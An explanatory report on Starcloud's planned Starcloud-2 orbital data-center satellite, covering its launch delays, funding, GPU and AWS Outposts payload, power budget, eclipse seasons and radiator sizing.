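# Starcloud-2: the plan to run an Nvidia Blackwell chip and an AWS server in orbit

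## What Starcloud-2 is and where the plan stands

Starcloud-2 is a satellite that Starcloud, a company in Redmond, Washington, intends to launch in early 2027 to do computing work for paying customers. It will weigh about 450 kilograms and generate about 8 kilowatts of electricity. It will carry an Amazon server, data storage, customers' equipment and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and are the main chips used to train and run AI models. Starcloud has flown one satellite so far, a demonstrator, and Starcloud-2 will be its first commercial one. It is a small, early example of an orbital data center, which is a satellite or group of satellites whose main job is computing and storing data for customers.

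Most satellites already carry a computer, but it is there to run the satellite itself. An Earth-observation satellite takes pictures and sends them to the ground for processing. Processing them in orbit could save time, because the answer to a question about an image, such as whether and where there is a fire, is a much smaller file than the image. *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) describes this as a use Starcloud has in mind for Starcloud-2. Y Combinator (2026), the start-up accelerator whose program Starcloud went through in 2024, says the company will first sell computing to other satellites and later pursue a larger ambition, which is to meet the fast-growing demand for energy.

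Orbit is attractive for that second purpose because it offers steady sunlight. Solar panels on the ground stop at night and weaken under cloud, but a satellite in a "dawn-dusk" sun-synchronous orbit is above the weather and rarely enters the Earth's shadow. It crosses the equator at about six in the morning, local time, and follows the line between day and night all the way round. The orbit keeps a fixed angle to the Sun because the pull of the Earth's slight equatorial bulge turns the orbit's plane by about one degree a day, matching the Earth's travel around the Sun. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the capacity factor of solar arrays in this orbit above 95%, meaning that over time they yield more than 95% of what they would at continuous full power. The satellite can therefore use smaller batteries.

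Power on the ground is harder to get. In the press release for its March 2026 funding round, Starcloud (2026) said that permitting and building new data centers and energy projects can take up to five years. Starcloud has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is not alone in reporting constraints. According to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*, 63% of Europe's new data-center capacity is going outside the five established hubs because of queues for grid connections and a lack of land. Companies that want to compute in orbit also hope to avoid using the millions of gallons of water that cool processors on the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*.

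Starcloud also counts cooling among the advantages of orbit, but its case here looks weaker. Deutscher relays the company's claim that orbital clusters do not need the complicated cooling systems of a data center on Earth. They don't need water, but a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so nearly all the power from the panels must eventually leave the satellite as infrared radiation from a large surface. The Next Web calls cooling the harder half of the problem. Orbit is also still too expensive. In an interview in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said he expected orbit to compete with the ground on cost only once SpaceX's large new rocket, Starship, carries cargo for less than about $500 a kilogram. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology investor SoftBank, dismissed space data centers in June 2026 as a bet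 on the AI race rather than a business.

Many companies are pursuing orbital data centers anyway, including SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and smaller firms such as Kepler Communications and Orbital, according to Broadband Breakfast. On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for its own data-center plan, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Starcloud therefore relies on a potential competitor for its launches. Johnston said in May that SpaceX would mainly serve its own work for xAI and Tesla and leave outside customers to others.

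Johnston, Ezra Feilden (now chief technology officer) and Adi Oltean (now chief engineer) founded Starcloud in 2024 as Lumen Orbit. It took its current name in 2025, though some directories, such as Factories in Space's *Starcloud (Lumen Orbit)*, still list both. That November, 21 months after its founding and with $3 million of early funding, the company put the 60-kilogram Starcloud-1 into orbit with an Nvidia H100, a GPU built for data centers on the ground. By August 2026 it had 25 employees and was moving into a 100,000-square-foot factory in Woodinville, Washington. It had also applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite communications, to operate 88,000 satellites with a total of about 20 gigawatts of computing, but the FCC had not yet approved the application.

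### The satellite on paper

SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* (May 2026) gives the fullest published figures for Starcloud-2. The 450-kilogram satellite should generate about 8 kilowatts and carry two laser terminals to connect it with SpaceX's Starlink network. That is about 100 times the power of Starcloud-1 at only seven and a half times the mass, or about 18 watts per kilogram compared with roughly 1.3. Starcloud therefore cannot simply scale up the Starcloud-1 demonstrator. It needs much bigger solar arrays relative to the satellite's mass, and a way to get rid of about 100 times the heat.

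Starcloud is building a deployable radiator to remove the heat, a panel that folds up for launch and opens in orbit to shed warmth as infrared. The company calls it the largest commercial deployable radiator sent to space. Starcloud's list of the satellite's other contents has grown. In July 2025, the company advertised on its website a cluster of GPUs, persistent storage, and its own thermal and power systems. Deutscher adds a module for backing up data. Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* (2026) names a chip from Blackwell (the generation of Nvidia data-center GPUs after the H100's), an Amazon server blade (a thin computer that slots into a larger enclosure), and a bitcoin miner.

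The computers will get only part of the 8 kilowatts the solar arrays are meant to generate, because the lasers, radio, cooling system and satellite controls will draw on the same supply.

Starcloud has said that Starcloud-2's orbit will be sun-synchronous. The more exact figures, an altitude between 600 and 850 kilometers and an equator crossing at 06:00, come from Starcloud's FCC application for its future 88,000-satellite system and may not apply to Starcloud-2. The crossing time matters because the argument for orbital computing depends on nearly constant sunlight. To get it, Starcloud-2 needs a dawn-dusk orbit, which is a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. A sun-synchronous satellite can also cross the equator at 10:30 in the morning, but at these altitudes it would then pass through the Earth's shadow on every lap.

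Starcloud now plans to launch more than one Starcloud-2 satellite. Johnston told SpaceNews in the spring of 2026 that the company would launch "a few versions" of the design while it waited for Starship, and by August it had booked flights for two.

### A date that has moved

On its website in July 2025, Starcloud gave its first public target, promising a satellite "fully operational in sun-synchronous orbit by 2026". The company presumably meant some time during 2026, because a literal reading would have the commercial satellite working within weeks of the demonstrator's launch. Its agreement with Crusoe, a builder of AI data centers that wants to run its cloud service on the satellite, had more definite dates. AI Magazine (2026) reported a launch in late 2026, with GPU capacity in orbit by early 2027.

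In a February 2026 LinkedIn post, Johnston announced that Starcloud's second satellite would launch in October with AWS Outposts on board, the hardware that Amazon Web Services installs at a customer's own site and manages as part of its cloud. Clint Crosier, who directs Amazon's aerospace and satellite business, welcomed the October launch in his own post, according to CRN's *AWS Is Going To Space With Data Center Startup Starcloud*. At the end of March, Starcloud wrote only that the launch would come "later this year".

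By then the October date may already have been slipping. At a SpaceNews event in Washington that spring, Johnston said Starcloud-2 would launch "in eight months", which would be November even if he spoke at the start of March. On May 27, after speaking to him, SpaceNews reported that the satellite would launch on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in January 2027. The report included no comment on the change from October.

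January 2027 is still the most precise launch date made public, but it was given more than six months ago. Reports from August 2026 are consistent with that date but don't confirm it. The Next Web wrote that Starcloud had booked two 8-kilowatt Starcloud-2 satellites on rideshare flights in 2027, on rockets that carry many customers' satellites at once. Deutscher also gave 2027. Neither named a month or made clear whether the two satellites would fly together. As far as public reports show, Starcloud-2 had not launched by early December 2026, and no newer date had appeared.

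Starcloud does not seem to have given a reason for the delay, so the possible causes here are guesses. The radiator was still in testing in the spring, and Johnston described its flight as a technical proof that the company had yet to get through. The laser terminals may also have caused delay. Starcloud announced its order for them only on May 26, and Starcloud-2 was to be the first satellite to carry them. An October launch would have left about four months for delivery, installation and testing. Rideshare may have contributed too, because the launch company sets the date and a satellite that is not ready must wait for another rocket going to a suitable orbit.

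Three months is a small delay for a space company. Vast, which is building a commercial space station, announced in 2024 that its Haven-1 outpost would use Starlink's lasers the following year, and SpaceNews now gives its launch as the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Starcloud has a better record, having launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025 after advertising it for late 2025. But the new delay has used up the slack in its schedule. Crusoe expected capacity in orbit by early 2027, and after a January launch Starcloud would still have to unfold the arrays and the radiator, check the computers and connect the lasers before anyone could rent a GPU. Another delay of a few months would probably make it miss that date.

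### The money, and which satellite it is for

Starcloud has raised $450 million since 2024, nearly all of it in 2026. On March 30 it announced a $170 million Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. The venture firm Benchmark and the investment group EQT led the round, which brought Starcloud's total funding at that point to $200 million. Starcloud reached a billion-dollar valuation 17 months after finishing Y Combinator, faster than any other company in the program's history. Reuters' *Starcloud reaches $1.1 billion valuation as AI space race heats up* (2026) covered the deal in the context of the race between Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's companies to move AI computing into space.

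SpaceNews' *Starcloud seeks more orbital data center funding shortly after unicorn status* cites an unnamed source confirming that, about a month later, the company was seeking at least $200 million more at a valuation of about $2.2 billion. On August 21 Starcloud announced that it had extended its Series A by $250 million. The investment firm Manhattan West led the extension, and Nvidia and Cisco Investments took part for the first time. The deal valued Starcloud at $2.3 billion including the new money, or $2.05 billion without it. Starcloud had put no more satellites into orbit between the two rounds, but interest in space companies had revived, which BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026) attributes partly to SpaceX's sale of shares to the public.

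Published accounts differ on whether any of the Series A pays for Starcloud-2. Trend Hunter wrote in April that it would. In its March release, Starcloud said the money would go towards designing and building Starcloud-3 (the much larger satellite that is to follow), a factory, new staff and future launch contracts. The next paragraph of the release mentions Starcloud-2 as a launch due later in the year but does not link it to the new capital. Goodwin (2026), the law firm that advised Starcloud on the deal, wrote only of "next-generation satellites", which could include Starcloud-2, though Starcloud uses the same phrase for Starcloud-3.

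The company's own account deserves more weight than Trend Hunter's article, which was produced with the help of AI and gives no sign that anyone at Starcloud was interviewed. The timing also partly supports the company's account. By the spring Starcloud had designed the new radiator and was testing it, so earlier money must have paid for some of the satellite's development. But that money came to only about $30 million for everything the company had done since its founding, and funds from different rounds can't be told apart once they are pooled. Some of the Series A may well have gone into finishing Starcloud-2. Johnston says the customer contracts he has signed will cover the satellite's cost.

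Starcloud (2026) listed three uses for the August round: manufacturing capacity, engineering work with Nvidia on a computer module designed for space, and the purchase of future launches. The announcement does not mention Starcloud-2. The two satellites booked for 2027 will together generate 16 kilowatts, less than a millionth of the 20 gigawatts that Starcloud has told its investors it is working toward.

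## Choosing the computers to fly

Starcloud has not published a parts list for Starcloud-2. Public accounts mention its GPUs, Amazon server, data storage and bitcoin miner, but not the number of GPUs, the amount of storage or the power each item will draw. Power is the tightest limit, because one top-end GPU can use 1 kilowatt of the 8-kilowatt supply.

### The GPUs

Only GeekWire has named the Blackwell model. Its reporter interviewed Johnston in December 2025 and wrote that the satellite would carry several H100s and a B200, one of the most powerful Blackwell chips. Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation* and The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation to build data centres*, both about the March 2026 funding round, mention one Blackwell chip but not the model.

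GeekWire's sentence most likely means one B200 next to a handful of H100s, but this isn't certain. The sentence is a paraphrase and is now a year old, and Starcloud named no chip for the satellite in its March release. Blackwell is also a family of products that includes the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The B200 normally comes in groups of eight, on a board that weighs 32 kilograms according to Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*. Starcloud would need a different board to hold and power a single B200.

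The table below compares the B200 with two versions of the H100. The SXM version sits on Nvidia's own boards, and the PCIe version is a slower plug-in card that uses about half the power. Starcloud has not said which version it will fly. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet, and the B200 figures come from Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides for the server maker Lenovo. The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, a precision often used to run AI models. Manufacturers tend to advertise twice these speeds, which the chips can reach only if half the numbers in a model are zeros, arranged so that the chips can skip them.

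| | H100 (PCIe) | H100 (SXM) | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s |
| 8-bit calculations per second | 1.5 quadrillion | 2.0 quadrillion | 4.5 quadrillion |
| Maximum rated power | 350 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Calculations per second for each watt | 4.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 4.5 trillion |

For language models, the B200's main advantage is its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 110 on a B200. Memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate text, because the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce each token (a word or part of a word). For one user at a time, the limit is about 48 tokens a second on the faster version of the H100 and 110 on the B200.

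On a satellite, though, work done per watt matters more than work done per chip, and the B200's lead is smaller by that measure. It does about 60% more 8-bit calculations per watt than the SXM version of the H100, but only about 4% more than the PCIe version. Its lead is larger for models that still work well when their parameters are cut to 4 bits. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, while the B200 can do 9 quadrillion such calculations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

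The B200 may offer little improvement over the H100 for radar, one of Starcloud's first markets. Turning radar echoes into an image usually takes 32-bit arithmetic. Lenovo Press lists 75 trillion of these calculations a second for the B200, and Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service in Germany, lists 67 trillion for the SXM version of the H100. The B200 is therefore 12% faster at this arithmetic but uses 43% more power, although its extra memory bandwidth should help.

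In Nvidia's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, Johnston predicted that Blackwell would improve AI performance in orbit by up to ten times over Hopper, the H100's generation. Nvidia's projections for fast language-model responses compare linked groups of at least eight GPUs, where the connections between chips add to the gain. A single B200 will more likely be two to five times as fast as an H100, depending on the numerical precision.

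### Why a standard Blackwell server would not fit

Nvidia sells a ready-made server with eight B200s, the DGX B200. According to its user guide, the server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, nearly twice what Starcloud-2's solar arrays should produce. It weighs up to 142 kilograms, about a third of the satellite's planned mass, and is 90 centimeters deep. Its power supplies need alternating current at 200 to 240 volts, but solar panels produce direct current. The air-cooled version relies on fans, which can't cool it in a vacuum.

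Starcloud could remove the casing and fly only the 32-kilogram board. But at their rated power, the eight GPUs would still use all 8 kilowatts available, leaving none for the radio or the processors that supply the GPUs with data. Nvidia lets operators set a lower power limit, so Starcloud could conceivably fly eight B200s and run them more slowly. However, it would be buying expensive chips to run them well below their capacity, and there are no reports that it plans to do so.

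In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, published as *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston said that the satellite after Starcloud-1 would be a "rack-scale" system of 10 kilowatts. That description is generous, because whether the supply is 8 kilowatts or 10, it could not run even one of these servers at full load, and a rack on the ground can hold several.

### Amazon's server

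In December 2025, Johnston told GeekWire only that the satellite would carry hardware from "one of the big hyperscalers" (the companies with the largest cloud services). The hardware turned out to be AWS Outposts. According to CRN, Johnston said Starcloud would be the first to launch Outposts hardware into space.

A customer runs virtual machines on Outposts hardware with the same tools it would use in an Amazon data center. The computing happens locally, but Amazon manages the hardware from one of its regions (clusters of data centers) over an encrypted connection called the service link. A hospital or factory might want this to keep data on site or get answers faster. A satellite operator has similar reasons, and customers who already use Amazon's cloud could move their software into orbit with few changes.

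The service link is the weak point. Amazon warns in its documentation that Outposts is not designed for places with little or no connectivity. If the link breaks, virtual machines already running continue and can still use locally stored data, but commands that go through the region, such as starting or stopping a virtual machine, may fail until the link returns. A short gap in Starcloud-2's laser connection should therefore do little harm to a job in progress. A gap that coincided with a server restart, perhaps after a radiation fault, could be worse. The virtual machines might stay off until Amazon's region could reach them again, which customers would see as an outage even though the hardware was healthy.

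Neither company has said which form of Outposts will fly. Amazon offers it as full racks about two meters tall and as single servers one or two rack units high (a rack unit is 4.4 centimeters). A 450-kilogram satellite could not carry a full rack, and The Next Web calls the hardware a "server blade", which also suggests something small, so it is probably a single server or parts taken from one. Starcloud would still have to replace the fans with another form of cooling and adapt the power supply. It has not disclosed the server's processor, its power draw or how much Amazon has helped to modify it.

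Amazon has tested computing in space twice before, but not with Outposts. In April 2022 the private Axiom-1 mission took a Snowcone, a portable Amazon storage and computing device weighing about two kilograms, to the International Space Station. Amazon's engineers used it from the ground to run image-recognition software on photographs taken aboard. The Snowcone was inside the station, where air could cool it and astronauts could reach it.

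The other test ran on a satellite that the Italian company D-Orbit launched in January 2022. Over about ten months, Amazon's software analyzed images on board, chose which to send down, and shrank image files by up to 42%. The computer came from Unibap, a Swedish firm that builds processors for space. Amazon has therefore shown that its hardware works in a crewed cabin and that its software works on a satellite, but it has yet to operate one of its own data-center servers in a vacuum.

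### Storage and a bitcoin miner

The satellite's "persistent storage" keeps its contents when the power is off. On its mission page, Starcloud offers customers on the ground two services, backup and "sovereign" cloud computing, kept physically apart from systems on Earth. The page doesn't list the storage capacity. Storage drives use little power compared with GPUs, so capacity probably depends more on radiation and upload speed than on power.

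The bitcoin-mining computer is a more unusual choice. Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that, when combined with a batch of transactions in a fixed formula, gives a result below a set target. The winner receives new bitcoin. Guessing faster is the only way to improve the odds, so miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that can do only one kind of calculation.

Johnston argues for flying ASICs because they cost much less than GPUs for each kilowatt they use. He says a B200 that draws one kilowatt might cost $30,000, while an ASIC that draws the same costs about $1,000. If orbit's advantage is plentiful electricity, a company can use that electricity with chips that cost a thirtieth as much. He also told GeekWire that the chips are by far the most expensive part of an orbital data center, "much more expensive than the satellite".

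The saving looks smaller once launch is included. Starcloud-2 weighs about 56 kilograms for each kilowatt it generates. Even at the $500 a kilogram that Johnston hopes for from Starship, launch would cost $28,000 per kilowatt, so a kilowatt of mining in orbit would cost about half as much as a kilowatt of B200, rather than a thirtieth. At today's much higher launch prices, the choice of chip matters even less. The argument works better for Starcloud-3, which Johnston describes as a 200-kilowatt satellite weighing three tons, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. Launch would then cost $7,500 per kilowatt at the same price, less than the GPU. These figures leave out the cost of building the satellite, which would narrow the gap further.

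Limited income is another drawback of mining on Starcloud-2. Johnston told SpaceNews that specialized work such as processing satellite images could earn 100 or even 1,000 times the usual price for an hour of GPU time, whereas a miner earns the same in orbit as on the ground. A one-kilowatt miner would also be such a small part of the worldwide network that it would probably take centuries to earn a reward on its own, so it would have to join a pool of miners that shares out small payments.

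A miner could still make sense as a way to use spare power. It needs almost no data from the ground, and it can stop at any moment without spoiling a customer's job. An occasional wrong answer caused by radiation would do little harm. Starcloud has not said whether it plans to use the miner this way, how many ASICs it will fly, or who makes them. The company's mission page does not mention mining, but the version from July 2025 predates Johnston's public remarks about it. Starcloud's March 2026 press release on its funding round also omits the miner, although Payload and The Next Web included it in their reports on the round.

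### Sharing 8 kilowatts

Running a GPU takes more power than the chip's rating. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 in a data center needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, networking and other equipment around it. At that rate, four B200s would need 6.8 kilowatts, leaving 1.2 kilowatts for the rest of the satellite, and a fifth would exceed the supply. Starcloud-2 could therefore run at most roughly four B200s at full speed, even without H100s, Amazon's server or the miner.

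The mix that GeekWire reported is easier to fit. The table below is an illustrative budget for one B200 and three H100s. Starcloud has not published a breakdown, and most of the figures are assumptions.

| Item | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 1.0 kW | Maximum rated power |
| Three H100s | 2.1 kW | Maximum rated power of the SXM version; the number is assumed |
| Processors, memory and storage | 0.8 kW | Assumed |
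| Amazon server | 0.5 kW | Assumed |
| Bitcoin miner | 1.0 kW | The size in Johnston's example |
| Lasers, radio, coolant pumps and satellite controls | 1.0 kW | Assumed |
| Losses in converting power | 0.8 kW | Assumed to be a tenth of the supply |
| Total | 7.2 kW | |

This leaves a margin of 0.8 kilowatts, or a tenth of the supply, which is thin for a satellite whose solar panels will weaken with age. Starcloud could save power by switching off the miner, choosing the PCIe version of the H100 (which would save about a kilowatt) or lowering the power limits on the GPUs. A shortage would therefore probably leave customers with slower chips, or fewer to rent at once, rather than cause a sudden failure.

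Starcloud has given conflicting figures for Starcloud-1's power, which makes the satellite less useful as a guide to powering Starcloud-2. The company promises that Starcloud-2 will have a hundred times as much power, which implies about 80 watts for Starcloud-1, but Johnston described Starcloud-1 to McKinsey as a roughly one-kilowatt machine with five GPUs. Both could be true if the panels produced 80 watts on average and batteries supplied short bursts of up to a kilowatt. In that case, Starcloud-1 could run its H100 at full power less than a quarter of the time, even if the chip were the lower-power version and nothing else used electricity. Starcloud-2 would then be the company's first attempt to keep data-center GPUs working around the clock, which customers renting them by the hour will expect.

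### Commercial chips or chips made for space

Spacecraft have traditionally used radiation-hardened processors, which are built to survive years of particle strikes. Johnston told McKinsey that these are extremely expensive and at least 100 times less powerful than the best chips on the ground. Starcloud benefits from that comparison, but it probably understates the gap for AI work. The hardened RAD750 that controls NASA's Perseverance rover runs at up to 200 megahertz and carries out a few hundred million instructions a second, while the H100 does more than a quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second. The two chips do different jobs, and a rover needs reliability far more than speed, but no hardened processor of that kind could run a large language model at a useful pace.

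Starcloud buys commercial chips, exposes samples to particle beams and then uses shielding and software to deal with the faults it finds. Before the first launch, Johnston told Nvidia that the company takes this approach because it has to compete with the kind of work a data center on Earth can do. The drawback is that Starcloud will not be able to repair anything in orbit, while a customer on the ground can replace a broken GPU. One of the five GPUs on Starcloud-1 failed.

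Many satellite companies have taken a middle way, using the small, low-power computers that Nvidia makes for robots and vehicles and its partners package for spacecraft. *Space Computing*, an Nvidia product page from earlier in 2026, calls two of these, Jetson Orin and IGX Thor, the leading hardware for computing in orbit. The Belgian firm EDGX sells an Orin-based computer for small satellites, including ones on five-year missions in sun-synchronous orbit.

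These edge computers are easier to power and cool, but they do less computing per watt. Nvidia rates the largest Orin module at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second for up to 60 watts, including operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Counted the same way, a B200 does about twice as much per watt. Sixteen Orins would therefore use roughly the power of one B200 and run at about half its speed. But if one Orin failed, the satellite would lose only a sixteenth of that computing, rather than all of it as with a lone B200.

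The better choice depends on the customer's model. Software that detects smoke in photographs can fit easily on an Orin, and a customer who needs only that has little reason to pay for a B200. A language model with 70 billion parameters would need more than one Orin at 8 bits per parameter, and it would run slowly because the Orin's memory is much slower than the B200's. Starcloud wants to rent out general-purpose computing, so it needs chips that can handle the larger jobs, and it is betting that enough customers in orbit will have such jobs.

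Nvidia is now adapting its data-center chips for space, which could spare later satellites some of this trade-off. In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, based on the generation after Blackwell, and Starcloud is working with Nvidia on it. Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on December 1 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin platform redesigned for space with SpaceX. Nvidia sells it as Kyber Galaxy and calls it "space-qualified", with partners supplying the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling. Johnston had chosen the B200 and H100s for Starcloud-2 before Nvidia announced either product, so Starcloud has to adapt chips designed for the ground.

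## Powering and cooling eight kilowatts

On Starcloud-2, the solar array will turn sunlight into electricity, the computers will turn the electricity into heat, and the radiator will send the heat away as infrared. Computing stores almost none of the energy, so if the satellite uses 8 kilowatts, it has to radiate 8 kilowatts of heat for as long as it runs. Johnston said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Greetings, Earthlings* that heat probably takes up 70% of the company's engineering time.

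### Sizing the solar array

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces it, according to SpaceWar. Good gallium arsenide cells, the traditional choice for spacecraft, convert about 30% of that into electricity. The cells cover perhaps 85% of a panel, and the rest is wiring, gaps and hinges. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 350 watts per square meter, so an 8-kilowatt array needs about 23 square meters, roughly the area of two parking spaces.

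Starcloud may choose cheaper cells. In an interview for MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), Johnston said gallium arsenide costs about a hundred times as much per watt as ordinary silicon, which converts about 20% of sunlight. He said space companies were switching to silicon because they now have less reason to save weight. At 20%, the array grows to 35 square meters. Johnston did not say which cells Starcloud-2 would use, but another of his figures suggests gallium arsenide. He agreed that a 100-kilowatt satellite would need an array slightly larger than a tennis court, or a little under 380 watts per square meter. Of the two, only gallium arsenide comes close to that.

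Johnston told Sequoia Capital that solar panels lose a few percent of their output each year and that Starcloud installs extra panels to compensate. At a loss of 3% a year, an array that must still deliver 8 kilowatts after five years has to start at 9.3 kilowatts, which takes 27 square meters of gallium arsenide or 40 of silicon. Starcloud has not said whether its 8-kilowatt figure is the output at the start of the mission or at the end.

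### When the sunlight stops

Johnston also told Sequoia Capital that satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit never enter the Earth's shadow. In its FCC application for the 88,000-satellite system, Starcloud (2026) promised only "near-continuous" power, which is more accurate.

Two tilts cause the satellite to pass through Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk orbit faces the Sun almost squarely, but it leans about 8 degrees away from the poles, and the Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south of the equator over the year. The tilts partly cancel around one solstice and add up to about 31 degrees around the other. A satellite at 600 kilometers avoids the shadow only while the Sun is within about 24 degrees of face-on, so for part of the year it passes behind the Earth on every orbit. The table gives results from a simple calculation that treats the shadow as a sharp-edged cylinder.

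| Altitude | Length of the shadow season | Longest shadow on one lap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 km | About 90 days | 21 minutes |
| 850 km | About 67 days | 16 minutes |
| 1,200 km | About 35 days | 9 minutes |
| 1,400 km | None | None |

Johnston told MCJ that a dawn-dusk orbit at around 1,200 kilometers gives sunlight all day, every day, which is nearly right. He added that radiation is much stronger there and that the solar cells would probably need cover glass. At 600 kilometers, the satellite would still be in sunlight about 96% of the time over a year, consistent with Sacra's figure of more than 95%.

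Rideshare customers can now reach a dawn-dusk orbit. SpaceX flew its first "Twilight" mission there in January 2026 with 40 spacecraft aboard, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX deploys NASA’s Pandora, other smallsats amid 1st ‘Twilight’ rideshare mission* (2026). The timing of Starcloud-2's launch could still matter. If the satellite crosses the equator northbound at 06:00, its shadow season at 600 kilometers runs from early November to early February, so a January launch would fall within it. If it crosses southbound at 06:00, the season falls between May and August, and a January launch would give the company a few months of unbroken sunlight for testing.

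Battery size depends on what Starcloud wants to keep running in the dark. Supplying the full 8 kilowatts for 21 minutes takes 2.8 kilowatt-hours. Lithium batteries last longer if operators drain only part of their charge, so a designer might install twice that capacity, which would weigh roughly 40 kilograms. Running only the radio, pumps and controls, at about 1 kilowatt, would take a battery of around 5 kilograms.

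Starcloud seems to prefer the small battery. Its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report* for the 88,000-satellite system describes small batteries that power critical systems during "rare eclipses" and are not connected to the main computers. The solar arrays would power those computers through voltage regulators, and the computers would stop whenever the satellite entered the shadow. At 600 kilometers that would happen about 1,300 times a year, so "rare" seems inaccurate. Johnston gave Sequoia Capital a slightly different account, in which a small buffer of stored energy sits between the panels and the chips.

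If Starcloud-2 follows the design in the filing, its customers could lose access to the GPUs for up to 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit during the shadow season. Software can save its progress and resume, but Starcloud advertises "24/7 access" on its website. A bigger battery would help only in part, because the array has to recharge it. An array that yields exactly 8 kilowatts in sunlight averages 6.3 over the worst orbit, regardless of battery size. To keep everything running in the dark, Starcloud would also need a larger array or have to slow the chips throughout the shadow season, which lasts two to three months a year at 600 to 850 kilometers.

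### Why a vacuum does not cool a chip

The space around the satellite is extremely cold, but in a vacuum heat can travel only through solid contact or as radiation, according to NASA's review of cooling methods for small spacecraft. SatNews' *The “Physics Wall”* (2026) describes the vacuum as a near-perfect insulator. A thermos flask also uses a vacuum to keep coffee hot.

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

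P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts and A is the area in square meters. T is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The emissivity, ε, is the amount the surface radiates relative to a perfect emitter at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

A single B200 would have to reach about 800°C to radiate 1 kilowatt from a surface the size of a postcard, and it would fail long before that. Its heat therefore has to spread over a much larger area before it is radiated into space.

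### How large the radiator must be

At 320 kelvin, or 47°C, each square meter of surface radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 320⁴, or about 535 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel sheds 1,070 watts, and shedding 8 kilowatts takes about 7.5 square meters. At 300 kelvin, each face radiates only 413 watts per square meter, and the panel must be 9.7 square meters. Radiated power depends on the fourth power of temperature, so a panel that is 6% cooler on the kelvin scale has to be 29% larger.

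These areas are too small, because the panel also takes in heat. NASA's review lists three outside sources: direct sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared glow. If Starcloud mounts the radiator in line with the solar array, one face will point toward the Sun. A fresh white or silvered coating on that face absorbs about 10% of the sunlight, or 136 watts per square meter. At these altitudes, the Earth's glow adds about 50 watts per square meter to each face. Reflected sunlight is weak above the line between day and night, so the estimate leaves it out.

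The table repeats the calculation for 8 kilowatts at four temperatures. The last column is for a coating that has darkened until it absorbs 20% of the sunlight.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per face | Area if nothing is absorbed | Area with a new coating | Area with a darkened coating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W/m² | 9.7 m² | 13.5 m² | 17.6 m² |
| 320 K (47°C) | 535 W/m² | 7.5 m² | 9.6 m² | 11.5 m² |
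| 333 K (60°C) | 628 W/m² | 6.4 m² | 7.9 m² | 9.1 m² |
| 373 K (100°C) | 988 W/m² | 4.0 m² | 4.6 m² | 5.0 m² |

Absorbed heat is another reason to run the panel hot. The panel absorbs 236 watts per square meter at any temperature, which offsets a larger share of its emission when it is cooler. With a new coating, lowering the panel's temperature from 320 kelvin to 300 increases the area needed by 41%.

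Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud's radiator would shed heat at about 50°C, close to the second row. He also said that a face turned toward the Sun can shed about 80% as much heat as a face turned away. That is achievable at 50°C with a coating that absorbs about 8% of sunlight, the value NASA lists for some new silvered films. Coatings darken in orbit, some substantially, and at 20% absorption the sunward face would shed only about half as much heat as the other. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would avoid most of the problem and cut the area at 320 kelvin to about 8 square meters, but the radiator would then have to stick out at a right angle to the solar array.

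A real panel is also coolest farthest from the coolant lines, so it sheds less heat than the formula predicts for its warmest part. Allowing for that and for some aging, Starcloud-2 probably needs a radiator of 10 to 15 square meters. That is large for a 450-kilogram satellite but smaller than its solar array, which has to catch far more energy than it delivers. Sunlight that the cells don't convert warms the solar panels, which radiate the heat from their own front and back, so it doesn't add to the radiator's load.

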